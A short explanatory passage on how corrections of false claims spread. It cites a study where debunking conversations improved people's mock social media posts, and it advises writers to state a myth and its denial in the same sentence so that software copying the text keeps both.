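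People who get a good correction may also pass it on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts, and the debunking conversations greatly improved the posts, while the conversations promoting a theory had little effect on them. Software may repeat the claim without the denial, as seems to have happened with the hot-dog championship. A writer can reduce this risk by putting both in the same sentence. For example, "Polybius is an urban legend about an arcade game that gave players amnesia" still includes the denial when copied alone. The denial may be lost if a paragraph describes the amnesia first and mentions three sentences later that nobody has found the machine.
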